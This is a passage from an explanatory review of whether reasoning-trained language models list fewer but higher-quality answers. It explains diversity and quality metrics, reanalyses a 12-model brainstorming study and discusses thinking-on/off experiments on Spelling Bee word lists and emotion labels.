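# Do reasoning-trained language models produce fewer but better outputs?

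## Counting candidates and judging their quality

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Since late 2024, developers have released many reasoning models, which write out reasoning before they answer. These models learn to do this through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, or by imitating reasoning texts from another model. This training has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but its effect on open questions, which have many acceptable answers, is less clear.

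One claim is that reasoning makes a model offer fewer candidates of higher average quality. A candidate is any idea, word, label or solution offered as a possible answer. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) made this claim about a brainstorming task in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, and attributed the effect to a design made for reasoning. The number of candidates and their average quality can both change without the answers becoming more useful. Researchers also use "diversity" and "quality" for several different measurements, so these terms need careful definition.

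### From prompt to answer

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of these steps:

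P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Each token also affects the ones after it, so reasoning written before an answer can change that answer.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The formula in *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) raises each probability to the power 1/t, where t is the temperature, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5 these become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at a temperature of 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a chosen total probability, and discards the rest before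 the draw, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. Always taking the likeliest text tends to produce bland and repetitive results in open-ended writing, according to earlier research that *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) reviews. Some of the variety in a model's answers therefore comes from settings unrelated to reasoning.

A reasoning model generates text in the same way, but it writes reasoning text before its final answer. Many products hide this reasoning from the user. Lambert gives an example in which DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, writes a short poem about a goldfish. Its reasoning lists "dart", "glide" and "swirl" as possible words for the fish's movement, and the finished poem uses "dart" and "glide" but not "swirl". Counting candidates in the poem alone would miss "swirl", so a model can list fewer candidates in its answer while having generated more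 overall.

Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the reasoning text on or off. Others, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, let the user choose a low, medium or high reasoning effort. A chain-of-thought prompt is an instruction, such as "think step by step", that a user can give to any model, whether or not it has had reasoning training.

### Stages of training

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. It continues a prompt instead of answering it. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" might continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

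Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, token by token. After this stage, the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. SFT alone can produce a reasoning model if the examples include reasoning texts from a stronger model. This is called distillation.

Preference training starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these judgements and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs without a reward model. With a reasoning model, developers must also decide which part of the output to score. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a model from the South Korean company Naver, describes a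 reward model that scores only the response and leaves the reasoning text free to develop.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to check the model's answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that returns 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training that maximises the expected reward. In one of Lambert's examples, the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, and the program compares the model's final number with 77. The model answers each question several times, training raises the probability of the correct answers, and the cycle repeats. A different correct solution receives no more reward than a repeat of the first, which is one reason to suspect that this training concentrates probability on few answers.

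### Breadth

The simplest measure of breadth is fluency, the number of valid ideas in one response. Haase and colleagues counted ideas after removing empty entries and leftover formatting. None of their prompts specified a number of ideas, so their count measures how many a model lists by default, not how many it could list on request.

Researchers can also give a model the same prompt repeatedly and measure how much the responses differ. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras drew 16 responses per prompt and removed any reasoning text before measuring. They converted each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and averaged the distance between embeddings over all 120 pairs. They also computed the Vendi score, an effective number of dissimilar responses, from 1 (all identical) to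 16 (all unrelated). They separately counted distinct word sequences, because a model can express one idea in many wordings.

A model with high fluency, meaning many ideas per response, may still repeat the same ideas every time it is run. Suppose one model always lists the same thirty uses for a brick, while another lists three uses per response, new ones each time. After ten runs, each has produced thirty distinct uses. The first model scores far higher on fluency but lower on a measure of difference among repeated responses.

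Wrong answers also differ from one another, so a model that stops making varied mistakes will give more uniform responses, which is no cause for concern. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety both among all responses and among only the correct ones on tasks with checkable answers. A fall in the second measure is more worrying because it means the correct answers have become less varied.

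The remaining measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and ten attempts include a success 65% of the time. In practice nobody knows p. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that putting an estimated p into this formula gives a biased result. They generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and use

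pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, this gives 0.78, while the simple formula with p = 0.2 gives 0.67.

Researchers average pass@k over many problems, and two models can swap rank on that average as k grows. For example, if one model solves problem A on 90% of attempts and never solves problem B, while another solves A on 40% and B on 10%, their average pass@1 scores are 0.45 and 0.25. At three attempts the averages are 0.50 and 0.53, and at fifty they are 0.50 and almost 1. Yue and colleagues therefore treat pass@1 as a model's average accuracy, and pass@k at large k as a measure of how many problems it can solve given enough attempts.

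A high pass@k is less useful to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. Chen and colleagues describe it as the result of letting an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best attempt. Their code-writing model Codex-S solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% had at least one correct solution among 100 attempts. Choosing from the 100 by the model's average token probability, without using the tests, solved 44.5%, which lost most of the gain from the extra attempts. The best temperature also depended on the number of attempts. For a smaller model in the same study, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100.

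### Quality

Quality also has at least three meanings. The most common is the mean score of all the items in a response. Haase and colleagues automatically rated the originality of ideas from 1 to 5, with higher scores for more unusual ideas, and averaged the scores of the valid ideas in each response.

For many purposes the best item matters more. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, argue that most organisations looking for an innovation would prefer "99 bad ideas and 1 outstanding idea" to a hundred merely good ones. They treat idea generation as repeated draws from a distribution of quality. The quality of the best idea then depends on the number of draws and on the distribution's mean and variance. The quality of the idea a group finally selects also depends on how well the group can recognise a good one.

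If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of ten independent draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of five is 1.16 above it. A model that cuts its list from ten ideas to five must raise its mean quality by about 0.38 standard deviations to keep the expected best idea as good as before, assuming the spread stays the same. This calculation does not apply to a model that drafts ten ideas and deletes the worst five, because it keeps its best idea if it judges them correctly. Judging the ideas is the hard part, and the human groups that Girotra and colleagues tested were weak at it.

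Another method is to count the items that reach a quality threshold, but the choice of threshold can change which set has more good items. Reinig and Briggs (2008), in *On The Relationship Between Idea-Quantity and Idea-Quality During Ideation*, had 14 groups of five students propose solutions to a business school's problems, and experts scored each idea from 1 to 4. One group produced 18 ideas with a mean score of 2.3, and another produced 69 with a mean of 1.5. The smaller set had more ideas scoring 4 (5 versus 4), but the larger set had more scoring at least 3 (7 versus 6) and more scoring at least 2 (23 versus 13).

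Across the 14 groups, good ideas made up a shrinking share of the total as a session went on. If language models behave the same way, a model that stops early loses a smaller share of its good ideas than of its ideas overall. But it is far from certain that they do, because Reinig and Briggs attribute the pattern partly to the limits of human working memory.

Some tasks have a definite set of correct items, for example the countries that border Germany. Researchers then use the following measures:

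- Precision = correct items listed / all items listed
- Recall = correct items listed / all correct items that exist
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a model cannot get a high F1 by listing everything or by listing one safe item. Measuring recall requires a complete list of correct answers. Open tasks, such as naming uses for a brick, have no such list, so recall on them can only be measured relative to a chosen pool of ideas.

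### Ten ideas, scored

Suppose a model lists ten ideas with scores of 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The mean is 3.0. The table compares this list with three shorter lists drawn from it. For precision and recall, an idea counts as "correct" if it scores 4 or more, and recall is measured against the correct ideas in the full list.

| List | Scores | Mean | Best | Scoring 4 or more | Precision | Recall | F1 |
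|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.0 | 5 | 3 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Top five | 5, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3.8 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A 4 dropped by mistake | 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| The 5 dropped by mistake | 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3.4 | 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

All three shorter lists fit the description "fewer but better". Keeping the top five raises the mean to 3.8 and loses nothing of value. This helps someone who has to read every idea, because it halves the reading, but it makes no difference to someone who wants only the best idea and can spot it at once.

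Dropping a 4 instead of a 3 still leaves the mean well above that of the full list, but one of the three good ideas is lost. Dropping the 5 is worse for anyone who wanted the best idea, yet the mean still rises from 3.0 to 3.4. F1 isn't much help in detecting these losses either. It is higher for both faulty lists than for the full one, and it is the same whether the missing idea scored 4 or 5.

In all of these cases, deletion alone raised the mean. A model that had become better at thinking of ideas could also produce a short list with a high mean. For instance, scores of 5, 5, 4, 4 and 3 have a mean of 4.2, and four of the five ideas score 4 or more. The count and the mean cannot distinguish this improvement from deletion, so a study would have to report the individual scores, or at least the best score and the number of good ideas.

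## Comparing deployed models on one brainstorming task

The claim that reasoning models produce fewer but better ideas comes from a comparison of 12 language models. Haase and colleagues wrote ten differently worded prompts asking for uses of a plastic bottle and ran each one 100 times on every model, collecting 12,000 responses in December 2025. They mainly wanted to know how much the responses varied with the prompt, with the model and by chance. Their remarks on reasoning models are a smaller part of the paper and are based on each model's fluency and mean originality.

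### The task

The task is a version of the Alternate Uses Task, which psychologists introduced in 1960. It asks people for unusual uses of an everyday object and measures divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025) describes the usual scoring, which covers the number of ideas (fluency), the range of categories, originality and sometimes the amount of detail. Among people, fluency and originality tend to rise together. Models that listed fewer but more original ideas would differ from this pattern.

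The baseline prompt begins, "Think of all kinds of things you could do with a plastic bottle." Five others add a sample answer, suggest fields to draw on, tell the model to avoid generic ideas, ask for step-by-step thinking, or call the model the most creative person on the planet. The last four make small changes to the baseline, such as reordering it or adding spelling mistakes. The prompts ask for "all the original and creative ideas" as a list of one-line entries, so the length of the list depends partly on how literally a model interprets "all".

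The automated service that scored originality timed out on 130 responses, leaving 11,870 responses with 566,916 ideas. Haase and colleagues used the commercial models through their providers' APIs and ran the open models on their own computers. They kept each provider's default settings, both to match ordinary use and because the same temperature setting affects models differently.

### Model, prompt and chance

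To separate the sources of variation, Haase and colleagues treated each response's score as a sum:

score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + combination effect + run effect

The combination effect covers cases where a prompt suits one model better than another. The run effect is the variation between runs of the same model on the same prompt. The table gives each effect's share of the total variance. The combination share for fluency is 100% minus the other three shares.

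| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Combination of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Repeated runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

A third of the variance in fluency comes from differences between repeated runs, so a single response doesn't reliably show how many ideas a model usually lists. Originality varies less from run to run and depends about equally on the model and the prompt.

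The average number of ideas ranges from 20 with one prompt to 63 with another, though wording accounts for only 4.22% of the variance and Haase and colleagues call its effect negligible. The share is small because two of the 12 models list several times as many ideas as the rest, and that gap makes up most of the total variance. Haase and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical model made for count data would have been more appropriate, though they expect the same broad conclusions.

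### Originality and the number of ideas

Haase and colleagues mark six of the 12 models as reasoning models. The table lists all 12 from highest to lowest mean originality across the ten prompts.

| Model | Marked as a reasoning model | Mean originality | Mean number of ideas | Standard deviation of the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | 4.06 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT 5.1 | Yes | 3.81 | 153.0 | 122.5 |
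| Grok 4.1 | No | 3.72 | 22.8 | 7.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 3.70 | 43.7 | 20.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B Thinking | Yes | 3.64 | 30.1 | 54.8 |
| GPT 5.2 | Yes | 3.63 | 157.5 | 67.4 |
| GPT OSS 120B | No | 3.58 | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner V3.2 | Yes | 3.53 | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Qwen 3 235B | No | 3.52 | 48.3 | 62.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 3.45 | 20.7 | 4.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | No | 3.44 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
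| Gemma 3 27B | No | 3.42 | 31.4 | 8.7 |

The evidence for "fewer but better" comes from Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3 235B Thinking. Gemini has the highest originality score and lists very few ideas. Qwen allows a closer comparison because the study also tests a version without thinking. The thinking version scores 3.4% higher on originality and lists 38% fewer ideas (30.1 instead of 48.3). Haase and colleagues suggest that reasoning removes weaker ideas. They attribute the effect to models designed for reasoning, because a chain-of-thought prompt did not raise originality in the same way.

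The other models do not fit this description well. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 are also listed as reasoning models, yet each averages more than 150 ideas, and GPT 5.1 has the second-highest originality of all. Haase and colleagues put these two in a separate high-fluency group and write that the number of ideas dilutes their average score. They also write that Gemini 3 Pro lists the fewest ideas, but in their table Mistral Nemo lists fewer. Mistral Nemo is a small model not marked as a reasoning model, and its originality is the second lowest.

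The six marked models average more ideas than the six unmarked ones (about 70 versus 28), not fewer as expected. Their mean originality is also higher (3.73 versus 3.52). Across all 12 models, the rank correlation between idea count and originality is about 0.15, which is close to zero for so few models and gives no sign of a general trade-off between the two.

### The Qwen pair

The two Qwen models provide the best evidence in the study because they are the same size and come from the same developer. The gain in originality is small, at 0.12 points on a five-point scale, but it appears with all ten prompts. The difference in quantity is much less consistent across prompts.

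For both models, the standard deviation of the idea count is larger than the mean. Since a list cannot contain fewer than zero ideas, this implies some very long lists pull the averages up. With the reordered prompt, for example, the thinking version averages 39 ideas with a standard deviation of 137. A single list of about 1,400 ideas among 99 lists of about 25 would produce both figures. The tables give no medians, which would show how many ideas a typical run produces.

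| Prompt | Qwen 3 235B | Qwen 3 235B Thinking | Difference in ideas | Difference in originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.5 | 30.9 | −35.5 | +0.09 |
| Sample answer | 39.6 | 28.4 | −11.2 | +0.07 |
| Fields to draw on | 48.5 | 25.2 | −23.3 | +0.21 |
| Avoid generic ideas | 18.9 | 17.3 | −1.6 | +0.08 |
| Step-by-step thinking | 51.3 | 32.0 | −19.3 | +0.10 |
| Creative persona | 18.7 | 20.5 | +1.8 | +0.22 |
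| Different wording | 67.3 | 30.9 | −36.5 | +0.13 |
| No titles or colons | 35.4 | 35.0 | −0.4 | +0.07 |
| Reordered | 23.4 | 39.1 | +15.7 | +0.11 |
| Spelling mistakes | 114.4 | 41.4 | −73.0 | +0.11 |

The misspelled prompt accounts for about 40% of the overall gap. Excluding it lowers the reduction from 38% to about 30%. The thinking version lists more ideas with the persona and reordered prompts, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance. The counts are nearly equal for two other prompts.

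Despite these irregularities, the average drop is probably real for this pair of models. Each model ran 1,000 times, and the gap of 18 ideas is roughly seven times its standard error. But the drop depends heavily on the prompt and on how often the non-thinking version produces a very long list.

The originality gain is also not consistently larger where the number of ideas drops more. It is largest, at 0.22, with the persona prompt, where the thinking version lists slightly more ideas. With the misspelled prompt, the list shrinks by 73 ideas but the gain is only 0.11. If the higher average came mainly from shorter lists, the gain should have been largest where the list shrank most.

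The thinking version's best idea could still be worse despite its higher average score, because it produces fewer ideas. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both models, the best of 48 independent ideas would lie about 0.19 standard deviations further above the mean than the best of 30. The thinking version's 0.12-point advantage would make up for this only if individual scores had a standard deviation below about 0.6. The published tables give the spread of average scores across runs, not of scores for individual ideas, so they do not show which model's best idea is better.

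It is also unclear how the two versions differ. Willison (2025) explains in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507* that the original Qwen 3 model had both a reasoning and a non-reasoning mode, and that Qwen replaced it in July 2025 with two separate models. The name "Qwen 3 235B" fits both the original and the later non-reasoning model, so Haase and colleagues may have compared either the original model with reasoning turned on and off or the two later models, which were trained differently.

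### Which models were thinking

Keeping the default settings is a larger problem for the other marked models, because a model that can reason may have reasoning turned off by default. Providers' documentation suggests that this was the case for three of the six.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025), published a month before the data collection, gives "none" as the default reasoning effort. OpenAI says the model behaves "like a non-reasoning model" at this setting. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the same default for GPT-5.2 and advises developers who keep it to ask in the prompt for an outline of steps. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude 4.5* states that extended thinking is off by default for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

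The remaining three probably did reason. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" as the default thinking level for Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen says its separate thinking model supports only thinking mode. Codersera's *DeepSeek V3.2 API Guide*, a weaker, third-party source, describes DeepSeek Reasoner as DeepSeek V3.2 in thinking mode. GPT OSS 120B is also unmarked, although it too is a reasoning model.

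| Group | Models | Mean originality | Mean number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, thinking on by default | DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen Thinking | 3.74 | 22 |
| Marked, thinking off by default | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.1, GPT 5.2 | 3.71 | 118 |
| Not marked | The other six | 3.52 | 28 |

This grouping supports the "fewer" half of the claim better, because the two GPT models probably produced their long lists without reasoning. Still, the models with thinking on list only six fewer ideas on average than the unmarked models. The contrast with the middle row is much larger, but it comes mostly from the two GPT models and could have more to do with OpenAI's training than with the absence of reasoning.

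The same grouping weakens the claim that reasoning-trained models produce better outputs. Marked models score almost the same whether thinking is on or off by default, so their lead over the unmarked group may come from something else. Several of the unmarked models are small, with 12, 27 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Gemini also accounts for much of the first group's score. Without it, DeepSeek Reasoner and Qwen Thinking average 3.58, the same as GPT OSS and not far above the non-thinking Qwen model.

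Defaults unrelated to reasoning also affect output length. Google describes Gemini 3 as "less verbose" by default and inclined to give direct answers, which could explain its short lists. GPT 5.2 has a verbosity setting separate from its reasoning effort, with medium as the default. More generally, Haase and colleagues acknowledge that what they call a "model" combines its architecture, training, default settings and hidden instructions with the system that runs it.

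### Prompts with a similar effect

Some prompts produce fewer but more original ideas from every model in the study, with or without reasoning. The persona prompt has the largest effect. Compared with the baseline, it cuts the average list from 58 ideas to 20 and raises originality from 3.49 to 3.89. Claude Sonnet 4.5 goes from 45 ideas with a mean originality of 3.50 to 15 ideas with a mean of 4.26. This change is much larger than the difference between the two Qwen models and takes only a few extra sentences in the prompt.

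| Prompt | Mean number of ideas | Mean originality |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 57.6 | 3.49 |
| Creative persona | 20.5 | 3.89 |
| Avoid generic ideas | 24.3 | 3.81 |
| Fields to draw on | 55.4 | 3.88 |

The instruction to avoid generic ideas works similarly. It may make a model leave out common uses it would otherwise list, but the results do not show whether it also makes the model produce new ones.

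The most informative prompt tells the model to draw on art, survival, education, science fiction and everyday tricks. Its results show that higher average originality does not require a shorter list. Originality rises almost as much as with the persona prompt, but the average number of ideas falls by only 4%. Eight of the 12 models list more ideas than at baseline, and all 12 score higher on originality. Gemma 3 27B goes from 31 ideas to 48, and its mean originality rises from 3.30 to 3.66.

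Forbidding titles and colons lowers the average count from 58 to 46 but leaves originality almost unchanged at 3.51. Most of the drop in count comes from GPT 5.1, GPT 5.2 and the non-thinking Qwen model, while several other models list slightly more ideas. Averages across all 12 models can hide such differences, but for the persona prompt and the instruction to avoid generic ideas, the effect has the same direction in every model.

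### Length and the originality score

Haase and colleagues found that longer ideas tended to get higher automated originality scores. The correlation between an idea's length in characters and its score was 0.35 overall and roughly 0.1 to 0.4 within individual models. Gemini 3 Pro writes the longest ideas, at 125 characters on average, so some of its lead could come from added detail.

To check this, they fitted a line predicting originality from length and compared the models on the originality that length did not predict. Gemini stayed in first place, and Qwen 3 235B Thinking moved up to third. Length therefore does not explain the ranking of these two models. But the adjusted scores still come from the same automated scorer, and the correction cannot separate padding from details that make an idea more original.

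An idea count would also include two wordings of the same idea as separate ideas. Haase and colleagues report that 99.5% of GPT 5.1's ideas were unique as strings of text, while Gemma 3 27B repeated specific phrases in 64% of its outputs. These figures show that Gemma often repeats itself, but some of GPT 5.1's 153 ideas could still be the same idea in different words.

In the paper's top 1% of responses by mean originality, 66 came from Grok 4.1 and 35 from Gemini 3 Pro. The paper does not mark Grok as a reasoning model, and Grok ranks third on average. Many of its top responses came from the persona prompt. These figures cover whole responses, so they do not show which model produced the best single ideas.

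Haase and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one object in one kind of creative task and did not ask for many ideas, and both limits bear directly on the claim.

### When the number of ideas is fixed

Other creativity studies provide little evidence about quantity, because they specify the number of ideas or use a scale that cannot distinguish long lists. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models in early 2025 and asked for 100 uses of each object. Some models, especially weaker ones, gave fewer than 100, but because the prompt set a target, list length did not show how many uses a model would give by default. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and o3-mini, which is, scored highest on the creative version of the prompt, with average percentiles of 78 and 77 relative to human answers.

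The same study also gave the models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten words that are as different in meaning as possible and scores them by the average distance between the words. The 14 models averaged the 60th percentile of human scores when the prompt named the test. The reasoning models scored lower, with o3-mini at the 36th percentile and two versions of DeepSeek R1 at the 46th and 23rd. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, also scored low, at the 43rd percentile, so the low scores may have other causes. But with the number of answers fixed at ten, these early reasoning models showed no general advantage in quality.

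In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 16 models for marketing ideas, one per response. In 11,012 comparisons by 678 people working in the field, DeepSeek Chat came first and DeepSeek Reasoner third. The differences were small, and the highest-ranked model would beat the lowest only about 61% of the time. Bhat and colleagues also compared ten responses to each prompt and found no systematic link between reasoning training and variety.

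They then gave the models more traditional creativity tests, including one that asked for as many uses as possible for a bicycle inner tube. A language model rated fluency from 1 to 5, and nearly every model received the maximum. Originality scores varied more, from 2.95 to 4.35, and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek Reasoner took the top two places. This is some evidence that reasoning models produce better outputs, though the correlation between these originality scores and the marketing experts' preferences was weak and not statistically significant. The fluency ratings can't show whether reasoning models produce fewer outputs, since any list long enough to earn a 5 received the same score.

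## Switching thinking on and off when a model must list answers

The two Qwen models in the brainstorming study may have had different training. A model with a thinking mode allows a stricter test, because researchers can run it with and without reasoning. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) uses this design to isolate the effect of reasoning, since the model stores the same facts in both runs.

This test is narrower than the original claim because it only measures how writing out reasoning changes an answer. A model with thinking turned off has still had reasoning training, so the comparison would not show any change that the training made equally to both modes.

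A model can raise the mean originality of its list just by dropping its less original answers. Tasks with a definite set of correct answers also avoid this problem, because researchers can count the correct, wrong and missing items in each list. Recall rises only if the list includes correct answers that were missing before.

### Whether "off" is really off

Turning thinking off removes the separate block of reasoning text, but the model can still reason in the answer itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, which has both modes. With thinking off, its answers to the MATH500 mathematics problems averaged 958 tokens, compared with 703 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode. Qwen3-8B also used words such as "wait" and "hmm" 646 times in these answers, while the older model never did. The switch still made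 a large difference. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,384 tokens and used these words 83,703 times.

A language model judge detected reasoning in 92–100% of the answers that three Qwen3 models gave with thinking off. To find out where it came from, Wang and colleagues trained one base model in three ways: on answers with reasoning, on answers without it, and on a mixture. With thinking off, the mixed version's answers on MATH500 averaged 2,971 tokens, compared with 430 for the version trained without reasoning. The mixed version was also more accurate (77% versus 53%), so the leftover reasoning probably helped.

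How often models reason with thinking turned off also depends on the type of question. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) turned thinking off, or down to its lowest setting, in six models. The models still wrote out reasoning in about 5% of answers to yes/no questions, 46% of answers to multiple-choice questions and nearly all answers to open-ended ones. When told to answer directly, without any reasoning, they still reasoned in 62% of open-ended answers, and their accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percentage points. The open-ended questions were mathematics problems with a single answer, so the figure for questions that ask for a list could be quite different.

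Any reasoning that a model still writes in its answer with thinking off makes the two modes more alike. Experiments that switch thinking on and off are therefore more likely to understate the effect of reasoning than to exaggerate it. This problem is smaller when the prompt asks for only a list, because that leaves little room for reasoning in the answer.

### Word lists in the Spelling Bee

*Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment, which uses 58 puzzles from the Spelling Bee, a daily word game in the *New York Times*. Players get seven letters, one of them compulsory, and must find words of at least four letters. If the letters are A, G, I, L, N, O and W, and W is compulsory, "wagon" is valid but "along" is not, because it has no W. The official solutions to the 58 puzzles contain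 46.7 words on average.

The study tested 39 configurations, each a combination of a model, a mode and a token budget. Five Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran with thinking on and off, at three budgets each. GPT-5-mini always ran with reasoning, at three levels of effort. The prompt asked for a list that was both long and cautious. It requested "as many valid English words as possible" but told the models to include only words they were confident exist in standard dictionaries. It did not give the number of solutions.

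With thinking on, Claude listed 19% fewer words and its F1 nearly doubled. All five Qwen3 models listed more words, by 10% to 178%, and their F1 rose as well. The number of correct words follows from these figures. If G is the number of words listed, S the number of solutions and C the number of correct words, the formula for F1 becomes

F1 = 2C / (G + S), so C = F1 × (G + S) / 2

For Claude, this gives about 15 correct words without thinking, from 0.360 × (37.5 + 46.7) / 2, and about 26 with thinking. Both figures are estimates because the formula is for one puzzle and the inputs are averages over 58 puzzles. The table shows each quantity with thinking off and then on.

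| Model | Words listed | F1 | Correct words (estimate) | Wrong words (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.5 → 30.4 | 0.360 → 0.680 | 15.2 → 26.2 | 22.3 → 4.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9 → 6.5 | 0.048 → 0.187 | 1.2 → 5.0 | 1.7 → 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.9 → 8.4 | 0.059 → 0.235 | 1.6 → 6.5 | 4.3 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.6 → 10.6 | 0.060 → 0.289 | 1.7 → 8.3 | 7.9 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 → 11.2 | 0.072 → 0.310 | 1.8 → 9.0 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
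| Qwen3 32B | 5.8 → 12.7 | 0.116 → 0.343 | 3.0 → 10.2 | 2.8 → 2.5 |

Two table captions in the paper define list length differently, one as all words generated and the other as valid words only. The estimates above assume the first definition, which fits the other results better. It implies a recall of 0.56 for Claude with thinking, close to the reported 0.574. Under the second definition, all 30.4 words would be valid and recall would be 0.65.

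Claude's result is the clearest case of "fewer but better" among these experiments. With thinking on, its list was shorter but contained about 11 more correct words, so thinking added correct words as well as removing wrong ones.

Tuck and Verma conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model check words and remove wrong ones, and does less to widen its search. Averaged over equal budgets, thinking raised Claude's precision by 0.414 and its recall by 0.208, and precision also rose more than recall in every Qwen3 model. But the gains in precision and recall are hard to compare directly, because a recall gain of 0.208 means almost ten more correct words per puzzle. Tuck and Verma also write that the Qwen3 models produced more wrong words as well as more correct ones, but the estimates in the table show the number of wrong words falling or staying level.

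The final lists cannot show how much of the gain comes from searching and how much from checking. A model might write down 60 candidates in its reasoning and keep 30, or find 30 and keep nearly all of them. Tuck and Verma note that testing whether models search systematically would require analysing the reasoning texts, which they did not do.

Claude's list was shorter with thinking than without, but it grew from 27.9 to 30.4 words when the thinking budget rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, and both precision and recall improved. GPT-5-mini's list grew from 31.3 to 34.4 words between medium and high effort, again with gains in both.

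#### Limits of the Spelling Bee results

The list lengths in the table come from each model's best token budget, and the paper does not make clear whether that budget was the same with and without thinking. This probably matters little for Claude, whose average F1 gain at equal budgets is 0.290, close to the 0.321 in the table. For Qwen3 30B, the average gain at equal budgets is only 0.130, compared with 0.238 in the table. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, that model's F1 with thinking was 0.058, so a model that runs out of tokens while reasoning can produce a very poor list.

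The Qwen3 models also performed poorly without thinking. The 4B model produced no valid words in about half of its runs, so some of the growth in its lists is recovery from failure rather than a working model listing more words.

The sampling settings add to the uncertainty for Qwen3. Temperature and top-p differed slightly between the modes, so thinking was not the only thing that changed. Tuck and Verma also applied a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. This could hurt the model in a puzzle where every word uses the same seven letters, and it could discourage the model from copying words from its reasoning into its answer.

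Letter puzzles may not be typical even of spelling tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested newer models on character-level tasks and found that thinking helped unevenly. Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when the prompt included one worked example, and Gemma4-31B did almost equally well with and without it on four tasks it had nearly mastered. The large gains in the Spelling Bee may depend on how much room a model has to improve.

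### Emotion labels

In the next experiment, reasoning shortened the list but also left out correct answers. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MER-R1*, studied a model that takes a clip's video, audio and subtitles and names the speaker's emotions. They had trained the model to reason before answering, and used an answer-only prompt to get direct answers. They scored the answers by broad emotion category, counting both "joyful" and "cheerful" as "happy", so that listing synonyms didn't raise a model's score.

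On five datasets, direct answers named more categories and had higher recall, while reasoned answers had higher precision, so their average F1 scores were nearly equal, at 58.5 for direct answers and 58.1 for reasoned ones. Reasoned answers scored slightly higher on two of the five.

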